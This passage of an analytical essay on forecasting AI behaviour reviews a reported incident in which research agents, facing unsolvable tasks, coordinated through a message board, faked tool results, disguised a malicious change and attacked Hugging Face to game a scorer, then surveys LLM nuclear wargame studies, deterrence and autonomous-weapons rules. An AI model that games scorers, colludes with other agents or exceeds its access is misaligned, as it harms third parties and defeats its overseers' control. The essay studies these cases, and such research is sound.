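But the two motives are hard to separate, because the record of an earlier run might show both a solution and how it was scored. METR acknowledges this, and adds that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them. Many just hoped to find something useful and share it. Most agents were probably interested mainly in the scorer, but there was also a good deal of opportunism.

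The method has its own weaknesses. A chain of thought can misstate a model's reasons, though these agents wrote quite openly about cheating. At least 7% of the transcripts contained tool results that agents had faked, but the cases the investigators found were small and obvious experiments. The more serious problem is that the agents reading the transcripts used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These readers made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading. In one case, the reader didn't make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change as a harmless one. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies by the readers but couldn't rule them out, and they had no time to check the 100 classifications carefully.

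The disagreement about motive matters for prediction. A forecaster who assumed that the agents wanted the right answers would have expected them to stop on the first night, once they had the flags. A forecaster who knew that they wanted a passing score would still have expected them to submit the flags. To predict the attack, a forecaster also had to know what the agents falsely believed about the scorer.

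### What OpenAI could have expected

OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare and unexpected combination of events, but several of the contributing factors were not surprising on their own. Reward hacking is an old problem, and ExploitGym had estimated that 30–40% of its targets might be impossible to attack in the intended way. In OpenAI's own tests, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent is an obvious candidate for cheating if it can't succeed honestly, has a lot of time, and comes from training that rewards persistence.

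Instrumental convergence roughly predicts that such agents would look for accounts and wider access, and they had done similar things before. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI later reviewed the research model's training and found that unauthorised probing of computer systems had become more common as training went on, and that training had sometimes rewarded it.

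Much of this is clearer in hindsight, since OpenAI did that review only after the attack and with better search methods. But by early July the company knew that agents had left messages for one another, reached the internet without permission and taken over an internal service. It could reasonably have predicted that some would do such things again. Predicting an attack on Hugging Face, or its timing, would have been much harder.

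The scale of the cooperation was harder to foresee. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would start a message board on its own. In a test of 300 separate agents, most likely none would do so, but among 20,000 agents the chance that at least one does is about 86%. Once a board exists, the other agents only have to find it, so the original rate hardly matters. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and over 90% of them quickly joined in.

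Some agents also ran experiments that could ruin their own runs, to give others information about the scorer. One with a large budget left was reluctant to end its run early for such an experiment, but others persuaded it to go ahead. If each agent had cared only about its own score, we would expect many to use others' findings without contributing, but METR noticed no free-riding. OpenAI thinks the agents' cooperation through improvised channels came from training in which they worked together through an official tool. If so, this is another case of training carrying over to a situation its designers had not considered.

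Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely changed what they did, so a forecaster who expected it to hold them back would usually have been wrong. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Among the exceptions, one agent refused to take part and another stopped a plan to email the owner of a dataset. The search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none tried to.

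The outside investigators had not expected all of this either. One called the incident "absolutely wild" and titled a post about it *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

It is unclear which factor mattered most. The questions that the investigators and OpenAI agreed on did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. METR also couldn't run the research model, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the attack. The investigators therefore could not test whether the model would have behaved differently if its tasks had been solvable or if there had been no message board to find.

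## Anticipating AI decision-makers in simulated crises

Unlike the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, researchers who simulate a crisis can rerun the same models with a different opponent, goal or deadline and see what changes. Most of these simulations are about war, because armed forces are trying out language models for planning and an adversary's leaders might come to rely on the models' advice.

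In an early study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five language models by having each one control eight invented nations. On each turn, every nation chose up to three of 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. According to Stanford HAI's summary of the study, *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), all five models escalated in ways that were difficult to predict, and in some cases they used nuclear weapons. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are long out of date, but later studies have also found escalation.

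### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, a model first assessed the situation, its opponent's credibility and its own ability to forecast, then predicted the opponent's next action. Finally, it chose a public signal of what it would do and a private action, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time and saw each other's signal and action only afterwards. A signal therefore couldn't help the opponent predict the action in that turn, but it could build or ruin the sender's reputation.

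The models chose from 30 actions, which they saw only as verbal descriptions. Payne gave each action a number, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population. All-out conventional war was 100, and a first limited nuclear strike was 450. The side whose action had the higher number generally gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a five-point lead won the game outright. At nuclear levels, an accident could push an action up by one to three steps, and only the side that had the accident knew about it.

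In every game, at least one side signalled that it might use nuclear weapons. In 20 of the 21 games (95%), at least one side reached level 450 or above. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which ran for 40 turns and in which neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. In 76% of games, at least one side reached level 850, at which a state threatens the other's cities. Payne describes the 95% as tactical nuclear use, but that figure seems to include accidents and two actions that are only threats, at levels 850 and 950, so the share of games with a deliberate nuclear strike may be lower.

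| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which it reached 450 or above | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games in which it reached 850 or above | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Games in which it reached 1,000 | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Average error of its forecasts, in points | 85 | 149 | 97 |
| Forecasts within 50 points of the opponent's action | 66% | 51% | 59% |
| Actions within 50 points of its own signal | 72% | 50% | 75% |

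Gemini made the only deliberate choice to start an all-out nuclear war, on the fourth turn of a game whose briefing said that the side that struck first would probably survive. GPT-5.2 never chose to start one, but accidents twice raised its actions to 1,000, the level for all-out nuclear war, from 725 and 950. Someone who saw only the outcomes would therefore conclude that GPT-5.2 was the readiest to start such a war.

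No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list in about 650 decisions, even when it was losing badly. After nuclear strikes and threats at 450 or above, the opponent backed down on the next turn in only 4 of 28 cases.

### How well the models predicted each other

Claude's forecasts were the most accurate and showed hardly any bias. GPT-5.2's forecasts understated opponents' aggression by 43 points on average, while Gemini's overstated it by 55 points.

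The scoring is much more lenient for conventional actions than for nuclear ones. All 11 conventional actions lie between 3 and 100, so a forecast of 50, a limited military probe, is within 50 points of any of them. Neighbouring nuclear actions can be 150 points apart. Payne also doesn't report how well a simple rule would have done, such as predicting that the opponent will repeat its last action, so it's hard to tell how much skill the forecasts required. Severe underestimates were fairly rare, with between 6% and 11% of forecasts at least 200 points too low, but one such error could lose a game.

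The average rate at which Claude's signals matched its actions can mislead, because the rate fell sharply at higher stakes. Signals and actions matched 84% of the time for actions below 200, but only 27% of the time for actions between 200 and 500. In that higher range, Claude acted more aggressively than it had signaled in 70% of cases. An opponent who trusted Claude's signals because of its record at low stakes would usually have underestimated how aggressively it would act at higher stakes.

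Payne considers this a deliberate strategy of building trust and then exploiting it, partly because of the models' written reasoning, which isn't always reliable evidence. Some of the pattern also comes from sorting the turns by what Claude did, because any player's most extreme actions are more likely to exceed its signals than to fall short of them. An opponent would need to know how often Claude followed through after giving a particular signal, which these figures don't measure.

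### What a deadline changed

Nine of the games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve ended after 12, 15 or 20 turns at the latest, and whoever held more territory at that point won.

Against other models, Claude won all six of its open-ended games but only two of six with a deadline, while GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of eight with a deadline. When these two played each other, Claude won all three open-ended games and lost all three with a deadline.

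GPT-5.2's average action rose from 78 without a deadline to 200 with one. It reached 450 or above in all eight games with a deadline, compared with one in six without (counting its game against itself once for each side). Claude's average barely moved, from 187 to 198. Claude's win rate fell from 100% mainly because GPT-5.2 had changed, so that rate had depended on its opponents' behavior as well as its own.

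A forecaster who had studied GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would naturally have expected it to make threats, back off and almost never go as far as a nuclear strike. That prediction would have been wrong in every game with a deadline. Someone who had studied only the deadline games would have expected nuclear strikes or worse, and would have been wrong in five of the six open-ended games.

Claude made a similar mistake within a single game. On turn 11 of 12, it led by 3.98 points and inferred that GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening, because GPT-5.2 had not followed through on a nuclear threat. Claude predicted a nuclear demonstration, which counts as 250, but GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities, which counts as 850, and won.

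The rules partly explain the change. On the last turn, the opponent cannot retaliate, and a player who is behind will lose unless it gains territory. In one game, GPT-5.2 reasoned that it was behind, had no later turn in which to recover, and would certainly lose if it held back. A forecaster who considered what the rules rewarded at that point might have predicted the escalation better than one who relied on GPT-5.2's record.

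But the deadline may not be the whole cause. Payne acknowledges that deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the effects of the two can't be fully separated. The open-ended games were about alliances and shifts of power. Those with a deadline included one in which the player's regime faced destruction and another in which the player was told that success required decisive nuclear action. Payne mentions that GPT-5.2 held back even in this last scenario in early rounds that didn't enforce the deadline. This suggests that the deadline mattered, but Payne gives no figures for those rounds.

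The number of games is also small. Six wins out of six are compatible with a true win rate as low as about 61%, which would produce six straight wins about 5% of the time. If deadlines made no difference, Claude's eight wins and four losses would still split this unevenly between the two conditions, in either direction, about 6% of the time. The same is true of GPT-5.2's results, but they aren't independent of Claude's because the two models played each other in six of the games. The change in GPT-5.2's behaviour is stronger evidence than the change in who won.

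*King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) concludes that testing a model in a single scenario may not be enough. That seems right whether the deadline or the scenario made the difference.

### Where the escalation comes from

Researchers disagree about why language models escalate in these games. Payne mainly attributes it to the models' own dispositions. In the same alliance scenario, GPT-5.2 playing itself never went above 125, while a game between Claude and Gemini reached 850. Payne suspects that training on people's ratings of its answers restrains GPT-5.2 by setting a high threshold for escalation, which a deadline can overcome. Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this, but it fits Rivera's study, in which the most escalatory model was the only one without such training.

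*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested how stable such dispositions are on a much larger scale. It gave eight models 9,514 prompts about nuclear policy, five times each. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose among five options, including a nuclear threat and nuclear use. The share of answers that picked one of these two ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Of the 28 pairs of models, 27 differed significantly. But no pair did on whether a state should seek nuclear weapons, so a model that stands out in one area may be ordinary in another.

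The models' answers also depended on details of the prompt. Seven of the eight models chose the nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, and three chose them more often when the prompt added that the state's survival was at stake and raised a nuclear strike as an option. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of the crisis prompts. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the order of the options each time, so some of the disagreement may be due to order rather than chance. Either way, a forecaster with an exact copy of the model could often estimate only how likely each choice was.

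These rates look far lower than Payne's, but a model has many chances to escalate in each game. The two players in Payne's games together made about 31 choices per game. If each choice had an independent 8% chance of being a nuclear threat or strike, 92% of games would contain at least one. Gemini had the highest rate of actual nuclear use among the eight models, at 1.9%, and at that rate only about 45% of games would include it. The repeated choices therefore explain much of the nuclear signalling, but probably not all of the nuclear use.

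*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) attributes the escalation to the text that models learn from. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written on how to end a nuclear war or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while their private doubts probably rarely reach the training data. This could explain why none of Payne's models ever made a concession. Jensen and colleagues cite an experiment in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese rather than English, which fits this explanation. But models trained on much the same text still differ widely, so the text can't be the only cause.

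The design of the game may also cause the escalation. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe a simulated border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. The AI players set their own goals and wrote their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. They avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. When the researchers gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the players again resolved the dispute peacefully, this time without demonstrations. Nuclear strikes occurred only when Red was given the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms.

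League and Dawson suggest that a game's objectives cause escalation, but they admit that three cases with a few runs each can't settle the question. Their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways, since it set no goals and let players choose their moves freely, and they don't know which difference mattered. Giving players a list of options doesn't seem to be enough on its own to cause escalation. A player choosing at random from the benchmark's five options would pick a nuclear one 40% of the time, and all eight models did so much less often. Payne's list also included plenty of peaceful options, but under his rules whoever escalated further gained territory.

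League and Dawson propose an experiment with one scenario and one fixed version of a model. The researchers would vary whether the players choose moves from a list or write their own, and whether they set their own goals or receive them from the game. League and Dawson think a few hundred runs would be enough to cover the four combinations. With 100 runs of each, the measured rate of nuclear use would typically be within about five percentage points of the true rate. If the models escalate mainly when the game gives them a goal, the results of earlier studies reflect the design of the games more than the models' own tendencies.

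An experiment with one model can't separate the effects of its later training from those of the text it learned from. Researchers would need to compare several models to do so, as League and Dawson propose for a later step. The two causes may also work together, since a model might use methods from that text to pursue whatever goal it is given.

Knowing where the tendency comes from would help a forecaster decide what to find out about an adversary's system. If the training text is mainly responsible, most models should share the tendency, and a publicly available model might be a good substitute for the adversary's. If later training matters more, the forecaster needs to know which model the adversary uses. If the game matters most, it is more important to learn what objective the operators set and what they reward.

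### How machine and human choices differed

A language model can predict the choices of an adversary's human decision-makers only if it chooses much as they would. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 21 teams of national security experts, 107 people in all, in a game about a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. Players first set rules for using a new AI weapon. The weapon then killed members of a Chinese maritime militia by mistake, and the players had to decide how to respond.

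GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 did the same for 8. Even this agreement may be weaker than it looks, because with only 21 human teams, a fairly large difference can be statistically insignificant.

In the first part of the game, GPT-3.5 was more willing than the experts to let the AI weapon fire on its own, and GPT-4 was more willing to let it choose targets. But both models were also more likely than the experts to prefer holding fire unless fired upon, so they were not consistently more aggressive. GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire at Chinese vessels when the briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of those priorities was to avoid escalation.

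The models also simulated discussions among the players on each team, who hardly ever disagreed. Lamparth and colleagues call this "farcical harmony". The models' choices did not differ significantly between instructions that called all the players strict pacifists and instructions that called them aggressive sociopaths. If someone had described a particular leader's character to one of these models to predict his decisions, they would probably have got much the same answer for any leader. Newer models may be better at playing assigned characters.

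### An AI that played Russia

In November 2025, George Mason University's National Security Institute had ChatGPT 4.0 play Russia against 15 military representatives from 12 NATO countries, most of them defence attachés. In the scenario, described in *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026), a Russian drilling platform had anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard under naval escort. The model's instructions specified how much weight to give various Russian institutions and penalised actions that risked escalation.

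The attachés and four outside experts on Russia found much of the model's behaviour realistic. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels, protested to the United Nations, stopped exports of Arctic oil, released staged footage and began deniable undersea operations. It kept up the pressure without starting an open conflict, and its response divided the attachés over whether to stay assertive or show restraint.

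But the experts found the model too logical and measured. It never threatened to use nuclear weapons, made no disproportionate moves and never approached another leader in private. Its plans went ahead without the delays, corruption and bad information that hamper real Russian operations. It tended to raise the pressure step by step whatever NATO did, and the players often couldn't tell what it was trying to achieve. It also made factual errors, such as offering Poland better terms for liquefied gas that Russia doesn't sell there.

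Wolfe attributes the caution partly to the penalty for escalation, and points out that the instructions described Russia's institutions but not Putin's personality. This fits the view that the game shapes much of the behaviour. A model that lost points for escalating made no nuclear threats, while Payne's models, which could gain territory by escalating, made them in every game. The comparison is only rough, because the models, opponents and scenarios also differed.

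The experts judged how closely the model resembled the Russia they knew, which makes sense if Russia's leaders make their own decisions. But if those leaders handed a decision to an AI system, the system might be as measured as the one in the exercise, and a simulation that added Putin's temper would be less accurate. To predict such a system, a forecaster would need the same model, or a similar one, with the same instructions and objective. Expertise on Russia would help the forecaster guess those instructions, but not judge how the model would follow them.

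Panda and Reddie argue that games between language models are evidence about language models, not about how people would fight a war. They are warning people who study human conflict, but the same point is a reason for anyone who expects an AI adversary to study such games. League and Dawson think teams of people and AI systems are more likely than people alone to make future strategic decisions. If so, a forecaster would have to predict both the system's advice and whether the leader will follow it. Payne's games had no human leaders, and in the George Mason exercise nobody on the Russian side could reject the model's advice on strategic grounds, so neither study tested whether a leader would follow the advice.

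## Planning against an opponent whose plans cannot be foreseen

When a state's leaders follow an AI system's advice, or let it act for them, the opponent is still a state, and its leaders chose the system, wrote its instructions and can switch it off. A planner can learn about those leaders from spies, published doctrine and their past behaviour, even if nobody can read the system's parameters. An AI system that acts on its own, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face, has no territory, and its goal may be unknown. But it runs on somebody's computers, and its developer may be willing to share records that a hostile state would keep secret.

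### Planning for what the opponent could do

One response is capability-based planning, or preparing for what an opponent could do rather than what it intends to do. A government that counts its neighbour's bombers can build shelters without knowing whether the neighbour plans to attack. This approach suits opaque AI systems well because the planner does not need to know their goals or explain their parameters. AISI collects the kind of information such a planner needs when it switches off a model's safeguards to measure its full ability.

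But an AI system's abilities are harder to count than bombers. A test shows only the abilities testers managed to bring out, and a developer can add new ones through further training or run many more copies. Even people who know exactly which actions a system is allowed to take can overlook a way to use them, as the designers of the hide-and-seek game overlooked box surfing.

A capable opponent can also do more things than anyone can prepare for. A planner who has to choose between protecting a power grid and protecting a bank still needs some idea of the opponent's intentions to judge which it is more likely to attack. And a state that arms itself against everything a rival could do may look as if it is preparing to attack.

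### Defences that work against many plans

In the two-site game, the guard could limit the average loss without forecasting anything. Real defenders can rarely calculate a strategy that does this, but they can look for a step that many plans share. An intruder who wants to steal data and one who wants to destroy it both need access, so strict limits on what each account can do hinder both. Backups reduce the damage from either. Defenders mainly need to know their own systems, which is usually easier than knowing the opponent.

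These defences fail when an attack avoids the shared step, or when there are too many attempts. If an intruder has to get past three independent barriers that each stop 90% of attempts, only one attempt in 1,000 will succeed. But if 700 agents, about as many as joined the attack on Hugging Face, each try once, the chance that at least one gets through is about 50%. Agents that share what they learn should do better. The barriers also may not be independent, since one stolen administrator's password might open all three, and an opponent that searches for weaknesses has good reason to look for one.

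### Threats from a machine and threats against one

Deterrence aims to change the opponent's decision instead of blocking the attack. Suppose an opponent would gain G by attacking and lose C if the other side retaliated. It expects retaliation with probability q₁ if it attacks and q₀ if it holds back. Attacking is worthwhile if G − q₁C is greater than −q₀C, or

G > (q₁ − q₀)C

All four quantities are the opponent's own estimates. The state making the threat therefore has to know what the opponent values, and the opponent has to understand the threat as intended.

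Planners can reasonably assume that a state's leaders want to stay alive and in power, but they may not know what an AI system acting on its own would count as a loss. A threat to shut the system down works only if shutdown would interfere with something it is trying to achieve. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran experiments that could ruin their own runs, so a threat to end those runs might not have stopped them.

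A state might also use an automated system to make its own threats more believable. A leader who threatens nuclear retaliation may back down, but a machine that launches automatically removes that choice. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop Again*, tested this idea in experiments with members of the public. Participants found automated nuclear threats more credible than non-automated ones. The evidence that automated threats also work better is weaker, because the second study found a difference in that direction but it was not statistically significant. Explicit nuclear threats also had downsides, particularly when they were automated. Leaders and their advisers may judge such threats differently from the public.

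The opposing argument is that an opaque system sends a poor signal, because an opponent who can't tell what will trigger it can't be sure that holding back will prevent a launch. Suppose, using invented figures, that automation raises the expected chance of retaliation after an attack from 50% to 90%, but also raises the expected chance of a launch without an attack from 0% to 45%. The difference, q₁ − q₀, then falls from 50 to 45 percentage points, so the threat deters less even though it is more credible. The opponent also has a new reason to destroy the system before it fires.

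Both arguments can be right, because automation and opacity are different properties. A simple device with a trigger that everyone understands could commit a state to retaliate in a way its opponent can predict. A learned policy would make it harder to show what the state had committed to. Payne's games suggest that an opponent couldn't safely rely on a language model's announcements, since Claude's actions often went beyond its signals when the stakes were high.

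### Threatening the state that builds the AI

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose a form of deterrence that doesn't depend on an AI system's goals. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. If a state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, perhaps by secretly disrupting training or, at the extreme, by striking data centres.

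Rival states have a motive for sabotage whether or not the builder can control its system. If the builder loses control, every state is in danger, and if it keeps control, it may be able to dominate the others. Rivals can therefore threaten the builder's leaders, who have a project to lose and can decide to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that sabotage is easy enough for this deterrence to exist already. To keep it stable, they recommend clearly communicated steps of escalation, data centres far from cities, and ways for states to see what happens inside one another's data centres.

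An important weakness in the comparison with nuclear weapons is that nuclear retaliation follows an attack everyone can see, while MAIM requires states to act on a forecast of what an unfinished project will become. A better training method might bring a project close to success without any visible change to the building. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list watching rival projects and defining thresholds among the problems without a purely technical solution. If rivals respond to this uncertainty by sabotaging anything suspicious, a state gains little from restraint, and the threat does much less to deter it.

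Sabotage may also only delay the builder, especially if it keeps copies of the system's parameters elsewhere. And an attack on a nuclear power's data centres could start a war, so the builder may doubt that its rivals would dare. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964. MAIM might still make states more cautious, but it offers no way to deter a system that has already escaped its developer's control.

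### Testing the opponent's model, or doing without it

A planner who obtained a copy of the opponent's model could run it. To get useful forecasts, the planner would also need the model's instructions, the software around it and a realistic version of the situation, since all of these can change what the model does. The copy can also go out of date quickly if the opponent keeps training the original. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to guard their models' parameters closely, which would make a copy harder to get.

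A similar model may be a useful substitute for the opponent, but the evidence from Go is mixed. The program trained to beat KataGo rarely beat other superhuman programs, though people who understood its trick could use it against more of them. So a substitute is probably better for finding types of weakness than for estimating how often the opponent will do something. Even tests on an exact copy can't show how a random choice will turn out, or what the opponent will do in a situation nobody thinks to test.

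Planners who have no such model may make riskier decisions. In *Algorithmic Stability*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, describes crisis games it ran in 2023 with 29 players, who each had at least ten years of experience in national security. They played Green, a nuclear power whose ally had a maritime dispute with Purple, another nuclear power. CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups with the same briefing, except that only one group knew Purple's AI capabilities.

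Purple's moves followed a script that the players didn't know. The first round was a tense crisis. Purple then struck two of the ally's bases, and in the last round it attacked military targets across both countries. In response to this last attack, the players who didn't know Purple's AI capabilities chose significantly more aggressive conventional responses than the players who did. They hoped that a strong response would make up for what they didn't know and prevent a larger war. The informed players kept their strikes limited to leave Purple a way out.

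The groups did not differ significantly in overall strategy, choice of targets or estimates of the risk of nuclear war. But in the first round, the uninformed players chose fewer of the mildest responses (4 versus 10) and more from the middle of the scale (23 versus 14), apparently to test Purple's reactions.

Some players worried that Purple's warning software would mistake extra surveillance for preparations to attack. CSIS thinks such software is more likely to miss preparations for a real attack, because wars are rare in the records it learns from. Players in the uninformed group also worried that cutting Purple's communications would leave its AI with outdated information and make its advice worse.

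With so few players, the games could easily have missed real differences, so they are weak evidence for CSIS's view that AI capabilities don't change strategy much. The difference in the last round may also be due to chance. CSIS reports at least six statistical comparisons, and six independent tests at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false positive about 26% of the time. Players discussed the crisis within their groups, so they may have influenced one another's choices. CSIS acknowledges that differences in age, gender and experience may have affected the results, and wants future games to include more players from outside the United States. The games can't show whether the aggressive response would have worked, because Purple followed a script.

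### What the rules on autonomous weapons ask for

A state can't by itself make an adversary's systems predictable, but it can set rules for its own weapons and try to agree on common rules with other states. The main US rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Its current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is meant to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements, such as attacks on the wrong target. DefenseScoop (2023) reports that the directive's oversight procedures are also meant to ensure that weapons work as intended and withstand enemy countermeasures. According to AGORA's AI policy database entry, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, people must be able to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways.

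The directive also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association and Human Rights Watch (2023) object that the directive doesn't make clear what level is appropriate.

These requirements may soon change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days. That deadline passed on 3 September, but the department doesn't appear to have published a new version as of early December. US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary in June, concerned that a rapid update could shorten testing or restrict human judgement.

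US military planning is moving towards more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the targeting doctrine the Pentagon revised in April foresees AI that initiates actions while people monitor it, and possibly "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department wants a new command for drones and other unmanned systems to begin initial operations by October 2027.

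The International Committee of the Red Cross asks for a binding treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrict the rest. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (Anews, 2026) explains that the committee is concerned about whether people can predict and limit a weapon's effects, because the laws of war require them to protect civilians.

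The UN talks have not yet produced a binding rule on predictability for autonomous weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that countries agreed in Geneva on 21 November to spend two years developing an instrument, but did not settle whether it will be legally binding. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The talks work by consensus, so a single country can block a new rule.

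### Whether a learned policy could comply

Whether a learned policy is predictable enough depends on what people need to predict. If a commander had to know every action in advance, a complex learned policy would not meet the requirement, but neither would Deep Blue or a human soldier. If the commander only needs to know where and when a weapon may attack, a learned policy could meet it, because engineers can enforce those limits with a separate program outside the network. It is harder to guarantee what the weapon will attack when the network itself has to recognise the targets.

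Testing can put an upper bound on how often such mistakes happen, but only if the trials resemble real use, and an enemy will try to create situations the trials didn't cover. Withstanding countermeasures therefore seems the hardest requirement for a learned policy to meet. KataGo kept losing to new attacks even after training against earlier ones.

A person who can intervene makes a weapon safer only if they are warned early enough. Someone who relied on KataGo's own estimate of its chances of winning during a ring attack would often have intervened too late.

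A weapon can also be predictable to its own side without being predictable to the enemy. For example, it might stay inside a fixed area and attack only one type of vehicle, but choose its route at random. If governments ban unpredictable weapons, they will have to define "unpredictable" so that the ban covers choosing targets at random but still allows random routes.
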